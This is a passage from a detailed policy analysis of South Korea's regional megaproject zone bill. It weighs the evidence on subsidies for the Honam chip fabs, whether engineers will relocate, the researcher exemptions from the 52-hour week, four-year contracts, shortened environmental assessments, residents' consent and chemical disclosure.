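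*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) found some direct job gains where American states and cities had attracted large firms, but no strong evidence that the incentives raised growth in the wider local economy. The job gains are encouraging for a region that wins a fab, but they do not show that the incentives were worth their cost.

Special zones may help poorer regions more than richer ones. Kim and Lee cite a Polish study in which special economic zones attracted investment and reduced unemployment in less developed regions, while the effects in richer regions were smaller or negative.

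### Applying this to a few very large fabs

The Honam plan depends on two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Most of these studies average over hundreds or thousands of companies, so their results are a poor guide to what those two will do.

The British finding on large companies is still a reason for caution, because big firms have other ways to finance a factory and more power to bargain for money they do not need. On 2 November, Lee promised companies that invest heavily in the provinces support worth up to 50 percent of their equipment investment, according to *이 대통령 “지방에 대규모 투자 기업, 설비투자액 최대 50% 지원* (이, 2026). If half of the 800 trillion won pledged for Honam went on equipment, support at the full rate would cost 200 trillion won. The National Growth Fund has set aside at least 80 trillion won for all the provinces, so the government will presumably have to cap the support or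 reserve the top rate for a few projects.

Fabs are harder to move than the businesses in the English study, which favours the plan. A small firm can move across a boundary for a tax break and move back later, but a company that has installed tens of trillions of won of equipment will not leave because a subsidy ends. It can still put its next production line somewhere else, so paying subsidies as each phase is completed would suit Honam better than making a large payment at the start.

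The American productivity gains may be harder to reproduce in Honam, which has few chip companies. Those gains went to factories that were already in the area, especially ones with similar workers and technology. In Honam, most suppliers would have to come later. Suppliers moving from Gyeonggi Province would bring jobs from the capital region, as the policy intends, but those moving from Daegu or Chungcheong would take jobs from other regions that the government wants to help.

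Some companies are already interested in Honam. By 9 September, 98 had signed agreements to invest at a proposed industrial park in Muan, the county that is also due to receive the new air base. Their planned sites cover about a million square metres, half of the park's industrial land (Hwang, 2026, *98 Companies Intend to Move into Muan National Industrial Complex Candidate Site*). The companies signed six weeks before the first zone bill reached the Assembly, but the government had already announced the bill's benefits, so they may have been counting on them. The agreements only express an intention to move in. Judging whether the park would draw companies away from the capital also requires knowing where they are now.

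### Are exceptional terms needed?

이병헌, the business professor who described the zones in June, thinks companies will not put factories or research centres in the provinces without exceptional incentives, because the capital region has better infrastructure and more workers. He also argues that the country needs a new kind of zone because the existing ones offered too little to attract investment. The earlier zones' weak results are equally consistent with his view and with the view that zones have little influence on where companies go. Distinguishing between the two would require an example of a company that refused a modest offer and accepted a generous one.

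SK hynix comes close to being such a case. In 2019 it chose Yongin over several provincial cities, including Gumi in North Gyeongsang, which had campaigned hard for the project. Access to skilled engineers was one of its main reasons. In 2026 the company agreed to build in Honam, which is farther from Seoul than Gumi is. By then the state had offered a large site, a support package, and promises of power and water. But memory profits had also soared, Yongin faced a long wait for its full power supply, and a president with influence over the company's business wanted the factories in Honam. Any of these factors could explain the company's decision.

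Honam probably needed something exceptional to win the fabs. The evidence is strongest for land and utilities, since a fab cannot run without them. There is less evidence that subsidies were decisive, and very little that the regulatory exemptions were. The special local development zones offered mainly exemptions and produced no measurable growth, though the zone bill's exemptions are much broader.

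Chungcheong probably needs less support than Honam. It is close enough to the capital region for suppliers to serve both, and Samsung companies broke ground there in November without the zone law. If the government offers the same terms in Chungcheong and Honam, it may pay for many Chungcheong factories that companies would have built anyway. Offering less support near Seoul and more farther away would reduce that waste and give companies a stronger reason to go to Honam.

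### Will the engineers move?

A company that builds in Gwangju cannot make its engineers' families live there. Lee took up this problem on 29 September, at the third review meeting on the megaprojects. He ordered officials to cover housing, schools, health care, cultural amenities and the industrial parks in a single plan from the start. He told them to find out first what workers' families needed and asked companies to pass on what their employees wanted, according to the site iNews24.

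뉴스토마토's *이 대통령, 29일 메가프로젝트 3차 점검…정주여건 논의* (2026) listed presentations by the ministries of land, education, culture and health and by the prime minister's policy coordination office. Korea Pro's *South Korea puts worker relocation at center of semiconductor, AI strategy* (2026) read the order as shifting attention to whether skilled workers and their families would settle permanently. It also suggests that, three months after the fabs were announced, the government did not yet know in detail what would persuade them.

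Lee cited the "innovation cities" as a warning. These are ten new districts the state built in the provinces for public agencies it moved out of the capital region, mostly in the 2010s. He said that few employees had brought their families because living conditions were poor. The official family relocation rate was about 58 percent in 2017, a figure that included single employees who had moved alone. The government then set a target of 75 percent for 2022.

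Moon Yoon-sang of the Korea Development Institute found in 2021 that the innovation cities drew people from the capital region at first, but that most later newcomers came from surrounding areas. Families moved into the new flats from nearby towns, which lost residents as the districts grew.

The innovation cities are an imperfect comparison for Gwangju, which has one advantage over them and one disadvantage. Many of them began as building sites on the edge of small towns, while Gwangju has about 1.4 million people, universities and large hospitals. But the state could order its agencies to move to the innovation cities, and their employees had to follow or resign. Chip engineers have more choice, because competitors in Gyeonggi Province would readily hire them.

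Young people in the capital region are reluctant to leave it. In 2022 the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry surveyed 301 young jobseekers living there, and about 73 percent were unwilling to some degree to work in the provinces. The most common reasons were the lack of family and friends and poor local amenities. The survey covered jobseekers in general, and a well-paid job at SK hynix might persuade some of them to move. Koreans in the industry talk of a "southern limit line" for recruiting engineers, usually placed around Giheung, in Yongin. This is a saying, and company figures on who accepts a transfer would be much better evidence.

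Distance will probably matter more than any single amenity. A married engineer can work in Asan or Cheonan, in Chungcheong, and live in the southern part of the capital region. Gwangju is more than an hour and a half from Seoul by high-speed train, so an engineer working there would have to move the household or live apart from it during the week. New schools and hospitals would make moving easier, but the engineer's spouse would still need to find a job there. The government's plans for settling workers seem to include little on jobs for spouses, though this could be the main obstacle for couples who both have careers.

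Technicians and equipment operators for the fabs can train locally, and at the same meeting Lee asked for enough education and training to let young people in the regions take the new jobs. Experienced process engineers, whom the fabs need on site to keep production running, are more likely to be scarce. The companies could rotate them in from Gyeonggi for a few years at a time. That would let the fabs open, but fewer families would settle in Gwangju.

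### Would the regions keep the benefits?

A region keeps more of the gain when wages, supplier contracts and taxes stay there. Whether wages stay depends largely on whether engineers settle in the region or commute. In an October column supporting the government's policy, 안 concedes that attracting one large company is not enough. 안 writes that the company's success has to spread to local firms and start-ups, and that universities and research institutes have to grow with it. iNews24 reported that Lee asked for concrete plans to share the gains with small businesses in the regions, although he announced no quota or target.

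Tax revenue is the most dependable benefit, at least when chip prices are high. South Korean cities collect a local income tax from companies. A company with sites in several cities divides the tax among them according to how many employees and how much floor area it has in each. Fabs have so much floor area that Gwangju would receive a substantial share even if many of the companies' engineers stayed in Gyeonggi.

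However, the revenue would be unstable. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made such heavy losses in the 2023 slump that they owed no corporate income tax for that year, and cities that host their plants, such as Suwon and Icheon, lost a large source of revenue. The zone bill's tax relief could reduce Gwangju's share further, depending on whether it applies to local taxes. A city that borrows to build schools and roads for the fabs would have to repay the debt even in years without this revenue.

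## Should researchers in the zones be exempt from the 52-hour week?

An engineer who moved from Yongin to Gwangju might also be covered by different labour laws. Park Sang-hyuk's version of the zone bill would lift the limit on working hours for highly paid researchers, let research staff average their hours over a longer period, and double the maximum length of fixed-term contracts. Choi Ki-sang's version would do none of this. Most of the argument has been about working hours, but the contract change could affect more people.

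### What the law allows now

The Labour Standards Act sets a regular week of 40 hours and lets an employee agree to 12 more. Until 2018 the labour ministry did not count weekend work towards those 12 hours, so a week could legally reach 68 hours. An amendment that year capped the week at 52 hours, including overtime and holiday work, according to an official guide to the amended act. The limit still does not apply to workplaces with fewer than five employees. Employers must pay at least 50 percent extra for overtime.

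Researchers already have more room than most employees:

- Staff on "selective" hours choose when they start and finish, and only their average week has to stay within the limit. Most employees can average their hours over one month, but those developing new products or technology can do so over three.
- With the employee's consent and the labour ministry's approval, a company can exceed 52 hours for a limited time. Since March 2025 a single approval for chip research can last six months, at up to 64 hours a week for the first three months and 60 for the rest.
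- Under "discretionary" work, a company and its employees' representative agree on how many hours a research job counts as. The researchers then organise their own time, and their actual hours can be longer.

An employer can generally keep someone on fixed-term contracts for up to two years, after which the employee counts as permanent. This limit does not cover people with doctorates who work in their own field, or some of the best-paid professionals, so longer contracts would matter mainly to technicians, equipment operators and office staff.

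### What Park's version would change

| Rule | Now | Park's version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of highly paid researchers | 52, with the exceptions above | Whatever employer and employee agree in writing |
| Averaging period for research staff | Three months | Six months |
| Fixed-term contracts | Two years | Four years, with compensation if no permanent job follows |

Lim (2026) writes in *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions* that the first change would cover managers and research staff with incomes in the top 3 percent nationwide. Jung described a narrower group, people developing new products or technologies. The difference may not matter much, because existing law already exempts managers with real supervisory powers from the limits on hours.

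*Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* (Yi, 2026) gives the current period for averaging working hours as one month, while officials said three. Both are correct, because the period is three months for researchers and one month for other employees. The officials' figure therefore suggests that the change is meant for researchers. If it covered everyone in a zone, production workers could also have much longer busy periods than they do now.

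In July the government was considering a fourth change, wider use of agency workers, who are employed by one company but directed by another. Current law generally bans them from direct production work in manufacturing. This change is probably not in the filed bill. 뉴스토마토 listed three labour provisions in Park's text, on researchers' hours, selective hours and fixed-term contracts, and the employers' associations and union federations named the same three. But all these lists were open-ended, and on the day of filing Jung still described agency work as under discussion. It could return in the talks between unions and employers, where 프레시안 expected it to come up alongside fixed-term contracts.

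### Thirteen weeks at 64 hours

A team that works 64 hours a week for 13 weeks to finish a chip design, then 40 hours a week for the next 13, averages 52 hours over the 26 weeks. Six-month averaging would allow this schedule, but three-month averaging would not if the busy weeks filled a whole averaging period, because the team would average 64 hours in that period.

A company can get around much of this by choosing its dates well:

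| Pattern over 26 weeks | Average, weeks 1–13 | Average, weeks 14–26 | Three-month averaging | Six-month averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks at 64 hours, then 13 at 40 | 64 | 40 | Not allowed | Allowed |
| 7 weeks at 40, 12 at 64, then 7 at 40 | 51.1 | 51.1 | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second pattern, the busy weeks span two averaging periods, so current law already allows 12 consecutive 64-hour weeks. Six-month averaging would allow 26 weeks. The proposal would therefore roughly double the longest possible run of 64-hour weeks without raising the total hours a researcher can work in a year.

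A company that averages working hours over more than a month must give employees 11 hours of rest between working days and pay the overtime premium for any month in which they average more than 40 hours a week. With 11 hours of rest, the required breaks and one day off, the longest possible working week is about 69 hours. Both protections would presumably continue under six-month averaging, but the published accounts of the bill do not confirm this.

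### Rest and pay under a written agreement

The exemption for the top 3 percent is much looser. Jung reported that a written agreement could set hours, breaks, days off and the terms for overtime, night and holiday work without following the Labour Standards Act's restrictions. None of the accounts of the bill mentions a minimum rest period to replace those rules.

On 23 October Lee asked whether anyone could survive doing research for 20 hours a day, five days in a row, 프레시안 reported. A rule requiring 11 hours of rest between workdays would prevent such a schedule, but South Korea applies one only to certain arrangements, such as when working hours are averaged over a long period. Unless Park's version contains a limit that the press has missed, it would let the employer and the employee decide whether to work such hours.

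A researcher with a basic salary of about 125 million won earns roughly 50,000 won an hour, so an hour of overtime costs the company at least 75,000 won. Over six months of 60-hour weeks, the researcher would earn 39 million won in overtime pay, nearly a third of the annual salary. Lee said a special law designed to avoid paying for extra work would be a step backwards. Employers have promised fair rewards, but if the agreement can replace the rules on overtime, the bill itself needs to guarantee the overtime premium.

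### How many people the 3 percent rule would cover

South Korea has about 21 million people with taxable wages, so the top 3 percent is roughly 630,000 people. They probably earn at least around 140 million won a year, judging by the number who earned more than 100 million in 2023. Most of them are not researchers and do not work near a future zone.

There seems to be no official estimate of how many researchers the exemption would cover. The estimate below uses rounded national figures and two assumptions, so it can only give the order of magnitude.

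| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Researchers employed by companies | 440,000 |
| Those outside the capital region (about a third) | 150,000 |
| Those above the income threshold (assuming 10 to 20 percent) | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Those working inside a zone (assuming a third) | 5,000 to 10,000 |

At first the number would be smaller, because the Honam fabs have not been built. It could later be larger if Samsung Electronics and SK hynix moved laboratories to Honam, because the AI boom has brought their chip workers enormous bonuses. If bonuses count as income, most of the two companies' chip researchers might qualify in a good year, including fairly junior ones. In a slump like 2023's, many would fall below the threshold and return to the 52-hour limit. A threshold based on basic salary or on several years' income would be more stable and would better fit the idea of exempting senior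 experts.

### How the same dispute ended in the chip act

The PPP and the DPK had the same disagreement over the Semiconductor Special Act of January 2026. Lee, who then led the DPK in opposition, hosted a debate on the researchers' exemption in February 2025. He said he had found it hard to explain why highly paid researchers who agreed to work intensively should not be allowed to. But unions objected, and the party kept the exemption out of the act.

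In March 2025 the labour ministry, still under the previous government, introduced the six-month extensions for chip research, which needed no vote in the Assembly. The dispute ended with a law that left the limit unchanged, although the ministry's rule had made it easier to exceed. The PPP continued to seek an exemption, and in December 2025 its lawmaker Kim Sohee proposed one for AI developers, with measures to protect their health, according to *Kim Sohee Proposes Labor Standards Act Amendment*.

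Lee now seems to favour a similar approach for the zones. When Park Gun-soo of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association asked on 23 October for an exemption within the year, Lee replied that the labour minister might be able to act by decree. He asked the two sides to consider whether they could change the existing decree or simplify the procedure. According to 장필수, the unions concluded that Lee had already made up his mind, and the suggestion exposed him to the charge that he was using a decree to hollow out the Labour Standards Act.

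Whether that charge is fair would depend on how far the decree went. The ministry can add reasons for granting a special extension and make approvals last longer, but the act would still require the employee's consent and an official decision. The criticism would be deserved if the decree turned approval into a formality, but not if it cut the paperwork and kept a ceiling of 60 or 64 hours, which would continue what the ministry did in 2025.

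### Talks without an agreement

On 15 September, the labour ministry proposed talks and said the government had not decided its position. The KCTU accepted two days later. 이지민 (2026) reported in *민주노총 “메가특구 노동 특례 논의”… 6년 만에 노·사·정 사회적 대화 참여* that these were the first national talks since 2020 to include both union federations. The 2020 talks, on the pandemic, produced a draft agreement that the KCTU's delegates voted down. Even if the negotiators reach a deal this time, union members may reject it.

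The KCTU wanted the talks to start without assuming that there would be any exemptions. The FKTU and other groups planned a joint action against the bill for the morning of 22 September, the day of the first working meeting, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *주52시간 예외 논의할 ‘메가특구 노사정 대화’ 22일 첫발* (2026). Negotiating while campaigning against the bill is normal for unions. The DPK did something similar when it filed Park's version during the talks, which the FKTU saw as an attempt to settle the result in advance.

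On 3 November, the day after the participants settled the agenda, labour minister Kim Young-hoon assured the KCTU that the bill would go ahead based on an agreement in the talks. Taken literally, this gives each side a veto over the labour exemptions. It also gives the unions little reason to hurry, since the current law stays in force until they agree to change it.

The ninth working meeting, on 17 November, dealt with working hours and health. Newspim reported that the two sides still disagreed. The KCTU rallied outside the Assembly the next day. No agreement has been reported since, and the talks have no deadline.

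### The arguments for longer hours

Employers say that research involves bursts of intense work, that rivals abroad can work long hours during those bursts, and that researchers earn enough to look after themselves. The PPP's Choi Soo-jin said the 52-hour limit was meaningless for advanced technology and that white-collar staff should work and rest without set times.

Researchers sometimes need to work long hours in bursts, because a team that finds a fault shortly before a design goes to the factory cannot easily hand the work to newcomers. But averaging and special extensions already exist for such bursts, so employers need to show that projects regularly exceed what these allow. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Asia Business Daily reported labour ministry data showing that chip companies have seldom applied for extensions.

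Employers could reply that the procedure deters them, because they need consent and official approval, and a researcher cannot always predict a difficult month. Low use could reflect either these obstacles or a lack of need. Simplifying the procedure for a year would help show which. If applications stayed rare, the case for a full exemption would be very weak.

The comparison with rival countries is less clear than it sounds. Lim reported that some companies are considering sites abroad with more favourable conditions, and that Germany's cabinet approved a draft bill in November to ease certain labour rules. But European Union law generally limits the average week to 48 hours, with exceptions, so Germany starts from a stricter rule than South Korea's. Taiwan is the more relevant rival. 장필수's magazine, 한겨레21, interviewed current and former TSMC employees about the unions' warning that overworked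 engineers leave for foreign companies. Such interviews can show that some engineers leave because of long hours, but not how many do. TSMC also leads the industry despite its reputation for long hours.

Unions doubt that an employee can freely refuse a manager who asks for a signature. This objection is strong for most workers but weaker for chip engineers in the top 3 percent, because competitors are eager to hire them. Their junior colleagues could face more pressure. If the senior members of a team work 65 hours, those still under the 52-hour limit may feel they have to keep up, perhaps without recording their time.

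The labour minister has taken a position between the two sides. In August he called it "perfectly legitimate" to discuss more flexibility for research (Jung 2026, *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized*). He complained that the issue had become so inflated that it was hard to discuss properly.

### Do longer hours produce more research?

In a 2025 survey by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, about three-quarters of 500 companies with research units said their research performance had fallen since the 52-hour limit took effect. The survey recorded the opinions of employers who wanted the limit relaxed, and did not measure patents, finished designs or time to market. No study seems to have measured how the limit affected the output of Korean chip laboratories.

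The best-known evidence on hours and output comes from munitions work, which is very different from research. John Pencavel (2015), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, used records of British women who made munitions in the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week, then more slowly. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Researchers may not tire in the same way, but tiredness can lead to harmful mistakes as well as slower work, such as missing an error that ruins a batch of test chips.

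In *Long Working Hours and Cognitive Function*, Marianna Virtanen and colleagues (2009) followed about 2,200 middle-aged British civil servants for roughly five years. This evidence is more relevant to researchers because the participants did office work. Those who worked more than 55 hours a week did worse on a vocabulary test than those who worked 40 or fewer, and their reasoning scores declined more. The differences were small, and the study could not rule out other causes.

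These findings support short bursts of long hours more than permanently long weeks. A few 60-hour weeks before a deadline may well increase output. After that, each extra hour probably adds less, and nothing here shows that removing the 52-hour limit would improve a company's research.

### What long hours do to health

Frank Pega and colleagues (2021) combined many studies for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization in *Global, Regional, and National Burdens of Ischemic Heart Disease and Stroke*. People who worked 55 or more hours a week had a 35 percent higher risk of stroke and a 17 percent higher risk of dying from heart disease than those who worked 35 to 40. The studies observed people rather than assigning them to long hours, so part of the difference may have other causes.

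The absolute risk of stroke is low for young engineers. If 10 in every 10,000 would normally have a stroke in a year, a 35 percent increase would mean 13 or 14. The harm also seems to build up over years, so one busy quarter is much less worrying than a career of long weeks. The exemption has no known limit on how long someone could keep working such weeks.

South Korea's rules on occupational disease may be more awkward for the government. When a worker has a stroke or heart attack, officials treat the link with work as strong if the person averaged more than 60 hours a week over the previous 12 weeks, or more than 64 over the previous four. Thirteen weeks at 64 hours would exceed the 12-week threshold. So would the first three months of a fully used special extension, so the present law already permits schedules the state recognises as dangerous. A ceiling of 60 hours averaged over any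 12 weeks would keep both the exemption and the extensions within the 12-week threshold.

### The American and Japanese exemptions

Supporters call the proposal a "white-collar exemption", after the American rule. But American federal law doesn't limit weekly hours for most adults. It requires overtime pay after 40 hours, and the exemption lifts that requirement for executives, administrators and professionals who meet tests of duties and salary. Lee, by contrast, insists on keeping overtime pay.

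In *Too Many Managers* (2023), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Bugra Ozel found that American companies used managerial titles far more often just above the low salary threshold at which they could stop paying overtime. Some of these "managers" had ordinary jobs. The top 3 percent is a much higher threshold, which makes such abuse harder, but it would become easier if lawmakers lowered the threshold or let a single large bonus count toward it.

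Japan is a closer comparison because it limits overtime. Since 2019 its "highly professional" system has exempted certain specialists, including researchers, who earn at least 10.75 million yen a year and consent in writing. Employers must give them at least 104 days off a year and adopt another health measure, such as a minimum rest between working days or a cap on hours. Few companies have used the system. Five years after it began, it covered little more than a thousand people, most of them consultants.

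Japanese companies may have found the conditions too strict, but they also had an easier option. Japan exempts research on new technology and products from its overtime caps without an income test. Employers still pay the overtime premium, and a researcher who works more than 100 hours of overtime in a month must see a doctor. This gives employers most of what the Korean associations ask for and keeps the pay that Lee demands. It does less to protect health, because researchers see the doctor only after they have worked the hours.

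There is no good evidence from the United States or Japan that exempting researchers from working-hour rules improved research. Those rules had little to do with the United States' lead in chip design or Japan's loss of much of its chip industry.

### Four-year contracts

The KCTU said that zones relying on four-year temporary contracts, agency work and long hours without overtime pay would not produce good jobs. Employers want to keep trained staff for longer without making them permanent. Longer temporary contracts could help while a fab is being built and started up, when the need for labour is temporary.

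South Korea had this argument before, in 2009, when the government wanted to extend the two-year limit on fixed-term contracts to four years because it feared mass dismissals as the first contracts reached the limit. The Assembly did not agree. A labour ministry survey of workers whose contracts ran out that July found that about 37 percent lost their jobs and about 37 percent became permanent, while most of the rest kept working without a clear change of status.

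A four-year cap would help the first group, who could stay for up to two more years, and hurt the second, who would wait longer for a permanent job or never get one. Which effect is larger in the zones depends on how scarce workers are. If the fabs struggle to find technicians in Gwangju, companies will want to make them permanent anyway, and the longer cap will matter little. The compensation in Park's version would protect the others to some extent, but the published accounts do not give its amount.

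## What happens to environmental review and local consent?

The dispute over the environment will remain even if the Assembly drops the labour exemptions. The Honam alliance objects to easier environmental permits in all three DPK bills, 한겨레 reported. Critics also object to residents' limited role, possible secrecy about hazardous chemicals, and looser rules on schools, health care and farmland.

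### How an assessment works now

An environmental impact assessment predicts what a project will do to air, water, wildlife and people, and proposes ways to limit the harm. South Korea has had three kinds since 2012, according to Shin & Kim's March guide for developers. A strategic assessment examines a plan before the government finalises it, including whether the site is suitable. An ordinary assessment covers a large project, such as an industrial park of at least 150,000 square metres. A small-scale assessment covers smaller developments and does not legally require developers to consult residents.

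The Gwangju air base is more than 50 times the minimum size for an ordinary assessment, which works like this:

1. A panel of officials, experts and residents' representatives decides which effects the developer must study.
2. The developer, usually through a consultancy it hires, surveys the site and writes a draft.
3. Residents can read the draft for 20 to 60 days. The developer holds a briefing, and also a public hearing if at least 30 residents ask for one.
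4. The developer revises the report, and the authority that will approve the project sends it to the climate ministry for review.
5. The ministry has 45 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer. The clock stops whenever it sends the report back for more work.

The *Environmental Impact Assessment Act* forbids the developer to start building before the environmental review ends. That limits how far officials can follow Lee's order to run all procedures in parallel.

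Public display and ministry review together take 65 to 120 days. The whole process often takes a year or more, because surveyors must visit in different seasons and the ministry often asks for corrections. Requiring fewer surveys could therefore save months, compared with the few weeks that a shorter deadline for officials would save.

Residents can comment on a project or sue, but they cannot refuse it. Shin & Kim's May guide discusses Supreme Court rulings that treated approvals as void when officials gave them without a required assessment. A poor assessment is much harder to challenge, because judges have generally asked whether it was so bad that it amounted to no assessment at all.

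### What the bill would shorten

The bill would not waive the assessment. 김 listed a shorter one among the exemptions open to every zone, but the government gave no number of days at its October briefing. The most specific account comes from the People's Health Institute, and it concerns the bill's special sites for renewable energy:

| Step | Ordinary law | Zone bill, for renewable energy sites |
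|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Required | Still required |
| Field surveys | As many as the study needs, often in all four seasons | Can be limited to two a year |
| Ministry review | 45 to 60 days | A deadline, length not reported |
| Permits for wetlands, emissions and reclamation | Separate applications | Deemed permits |

Critics have good reason to worry about the limit on surveys. If a developer planned solar panels beside a mudflat on the Honam coast and sent surveyors in May and September, the surveyors would see many of the migrating shorebirds that stop there but miss the ducks and geese that spend the winter. Two well-timed visits may be enough for a site already covered in concrete.

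Ordinary law already sets a deadline for the ministry, so a new deadline would matter only if it were shorter or if the ministry's silence counted as agreement. It is also unclear whether the limit on surveys would apply to chip factories. The enforcement decree may settle both points.

A faster review also needs a reviewer willing to object. Since October 2025, one ministry has handled both environmental review and energy policy, so the officials who assess the megaprojects work for the minister who must find power for those projects. Environmental groups filed a criminal complaint against the minister, Kim Sung-whan, on Environment Day in June. They accused the ministry of becoming a department for supporting development, according to 한겨레21.

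### Have faster reviews missed harms before?

No study seems to have compared the accuracy of short and long assessments in South Korea, so the evidence comes from individual projects.

The most troubling case is the Four Rivers project, under which the government built 16 weirs from 2009. In 2018 the Board of Audit and Inspection found that the environment ministry had cut two reviews, which normally took about five and ten months, to two or three months each. The ministry had warned the president's office that the weirs could cause algal growth, and the office asked it to avoid the subject. Thick algal blooms later appeared on the rivers, especially the Nakdong. But the ministry knew of the risk before the reviews began, so political pressure probably did more damage than the lack of time.

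A rushed or weak review can also delay a project later. In September 2025 the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the basic plan for an airport at Saemangeum. It found that the land ministry had underestimated the risk of bird strikes and had not properly considered the effects on a nearby tidal flat. The ministry appealed. No special law had shortened that assessment, so the case is better evidence that careless reviews can cause delays than that fast ones can.

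The Gadeokdo airport act of 2021 let the government skip a preliminary feasibility study but kept the environmental assessment. On the day it passed, a lawmaker proposed a similar exemption for railways and other transport around big cities, according to Park's *On the Day the Gadeok Special Act Passed*. In 2025 the builders chosen for the airport said they needed 108 months instead of 84, partly because of the soft seabed, and then withdrew. The opening has slipped from 2029 to 2035. Skipping the feasibility study did not prevent the delay, though a study might not have found the seabed problem.

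Simplified approval looks better under an earlier law, which since 2008 has let developers of industrial parks merge several plans and hearings, with a target of six months for approval. SK hynix's park at Yongin used this procedure and still took 23 months to approve, but part of that time was spent on a real dispute with the neighbouring city of Anseong, which objected to the waste water that would flow into its streams and reservoir. In January 2021 the local governments and companies signed an agreement on water quality and help for Anseong, and approval followed in March.

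These cases became known because something went wrong or somebody objected, so they are weak evidence of how often a quick review is harmless. There were also earlier warnings about the general approach. Kang Mun-soo (2010), in *A Study on the Improvement Direction of Special Laws Related to Regional Development*, found that special acts had given regions more chances to develop, but had also overlapped and conflicted with general laws and pushed through sudden development in particular places.

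More time would not fix every bad environmental assessment. In 2020 the environment ministry's regional office rejected the report on Busan's planned Daejeo Bridge because the consultancy had falsified survey records. Developers choose and pay the consultancies that assess their projects, and the zone bill is not known to change that.

### Are residents and local councils shut out?

Jin Young-jong, co-chair of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, told the press conference on 10 November that the bill excluded residents, local governments and local councils, 박 reported. But governors and mayors do have a role, since they apply for the zones and can halt a project on site. Jin is right about the councils, which the institute could not find mentioned anywhere in the bill.

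Residents can speak at a hearing on the zone plan, but nobody has to act on what they say. A company's investment proposal has more weight because the applicant normally has to accept it. It is unclear how the hearing on the zone plan would relate to the later one on the environmental assessment. If the first replaced the second, residents would have to comment before they knew what the factory would emit.

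The DPK replies that the zones come from local demand. In May its policy chief, Han Jeong-ae, promised that companies and local governments would design them and the central government would supply the exemptions, according to Asia Economy's *Democratic Party Announces 'Mega Special Zone' Pledge*. At a meeting in September, the party and the government said that local councils and civil society were among five groups that had to act together. The bill does not yet give either of those two a role.

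South Korean law sometimes gives residents a vote as well as a hearing. Under a 2013 act, relocating a military airport requires a vote by residents of the area chosen to receive it. Residents also voted on the country's first permanent site for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. After nearly two decades of failed attempts to impose a site, the government offered 300 billion won and let four places compete. In November 2005, almost 90 percent of voters in Gyeongju voted in favor.

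Money helped win that vote, but a vote could also block a project the country needs. That risk would be small for the Honam fabs, because even the alliance against the DPK's bills wants a chip zone. It would be much greater for a power line or an enlarged dam. 장필수 pointed out that supplying the fabs with water would require sacrifices from farmers and from people whose land would be flooded, and their consent is the hardest to get.

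### Is the law "region-led"?

Critics say that the central government and companies would hold the real power. They are right about the central government. The industry minister designates the zones, and the words "region-led" appear only in the bill's title and statement of purpose, according to the institute.

A company can set much of the agenda, though it cannot approve its own plan. On 9 October SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, visited the planned site in Gwangju and said he would start building even if power and water came late. Min Hyung-bae, who heads the merged government of Gwangju and South Jeolla, promised him land, utilities and good living conditions. Three ministers visited the site over the next six days. The institute found no report that the local government had sought residents' agreement first.

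Some of the suspicion also comes from what employers want. When KEF asked companies in July what the zones needed to succeed, the most common answer, given by 42.9 percent, was to waive or postpone core rules on labour, safety and the environment. Kim Min-seok has promised that the provinces will lead future industries, but his promise does not give the provinces any powers.

The enforcement decree could make some difference by defining the "special reason" for which a governor may reject a company's plan. A broad definition, covering water shortages or strong local opposition, would give the regions real bargaining power, while a narrow one would leave them little choice but to accept the plan.

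Giving regions more power might not protect the environment. Supporters of Lee's regional programme are discussing whether local governments should take over reviewing environmental assessments, according to 전자신문's *[ET시론] 환경영향평가, 규제가 아닌 기술로 돌아가야* (2026), an opinion column. Jeju and Gangwon already review many of their own assessments. Under that change, a governor who had applied for a zone and promised land to a company would also judge the harm its factory might do.

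### Could companies hide the names of chemicals?

가원 and the Progressive Party fear that the bill would let companies keep the names of hazardous chemicals secret, but companies can already do so in some cases. Since 2021 they have needed the labour ministry's approval to leave a chemical's name off the safety data sheet they give to workers, and they cannot withhold the names of certain very dangerous substances. Doctors treating a sick worker can ask for the missing information.

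The bill's potential harm depends on which of these limits it would remove. Replacing approval with a simple notice would be a serious change, and letting companies hide the most dangerous substances would be worse. A faster decision under the same standards would do little harm. Neither critic has said which of these changes the bill contains, and apart from Lee's general promise on safety rules, no official seems to have responded to their criticism.

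The critics care so much because of what happened to earlier chip workers. In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, a 22-year-old who had worked at Samsung's Giheung chip plant, died of leukaemia. Her father and the campaign group Banolim spent years seeking recognition that the work had made employees ill, and Samsung apologised in 2018. Sick workers had to show what they had been exposed to, but the company had most of the evidence.

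The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 2017, in the case of a woman who developed multiple sclerosis after working at a Samsung display factory. Samsung and the labour ministry had withheld information about the chemicals there, partly as trade secrets. The court held that judges should count this lack of evidence in the worker's favour. The ruling helps workers claim compensation after they fall ill, but it does not help anyone learn of the danger beforehand.

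After an accident, firefighters and neighbours need to know quickly what has escaped, but they do not need to know how the chips are made. In 2012 a leak of hydrofluoric acid, which chip makers use for cleaning and etching, killed five workers at a chemical company in Gumi, damaged crops and sent thousands of residents to doctors. In January 2013 the same acid leaked at Samsung's Hwaseong chip plant, killing one worker, and the company took more than a day to report it.

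A law passed in 2019 already bars public bodies from releasing information about "national core technology", which includes much of chip making. Companies would therefore have considerable protection from competitors even without a new exemption. That weakens the case for letting them withhold chemical names from their own workers.

### Hospitals, schools and farmland

The Honam alliance fears that Park's version of the law could lead to for-profit hospitals and elite schools. South Korean hospitals generally have to be non-profit or belong to doctors or public bodies. Free economic zones and Jeju have allowed exceptions for foreign investors for about two decades, but no for-profit hospital seems to have treated a patient under them. The one that came closest, in Jeju, received a licence in 2018 on condition that it served only foreigners, and lost it the next year.

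A similar clause in the zone bill might therefore change very little. It could matter more if it let Korean companies invest or let the hospitals treat Korean patients freely, but the published accounts do not cover either point.

Schools are a more realistic concern, because investors do open them. Incheon's free economic zone has had an international school since 2010, with fees far beyond most families' means. The government would reply that engineers won't bring their children to Gwangju without good schools. An international school might persuade some of them, but it wouldn't help most local children. Improving public schools would help both groups, though it would take longer.

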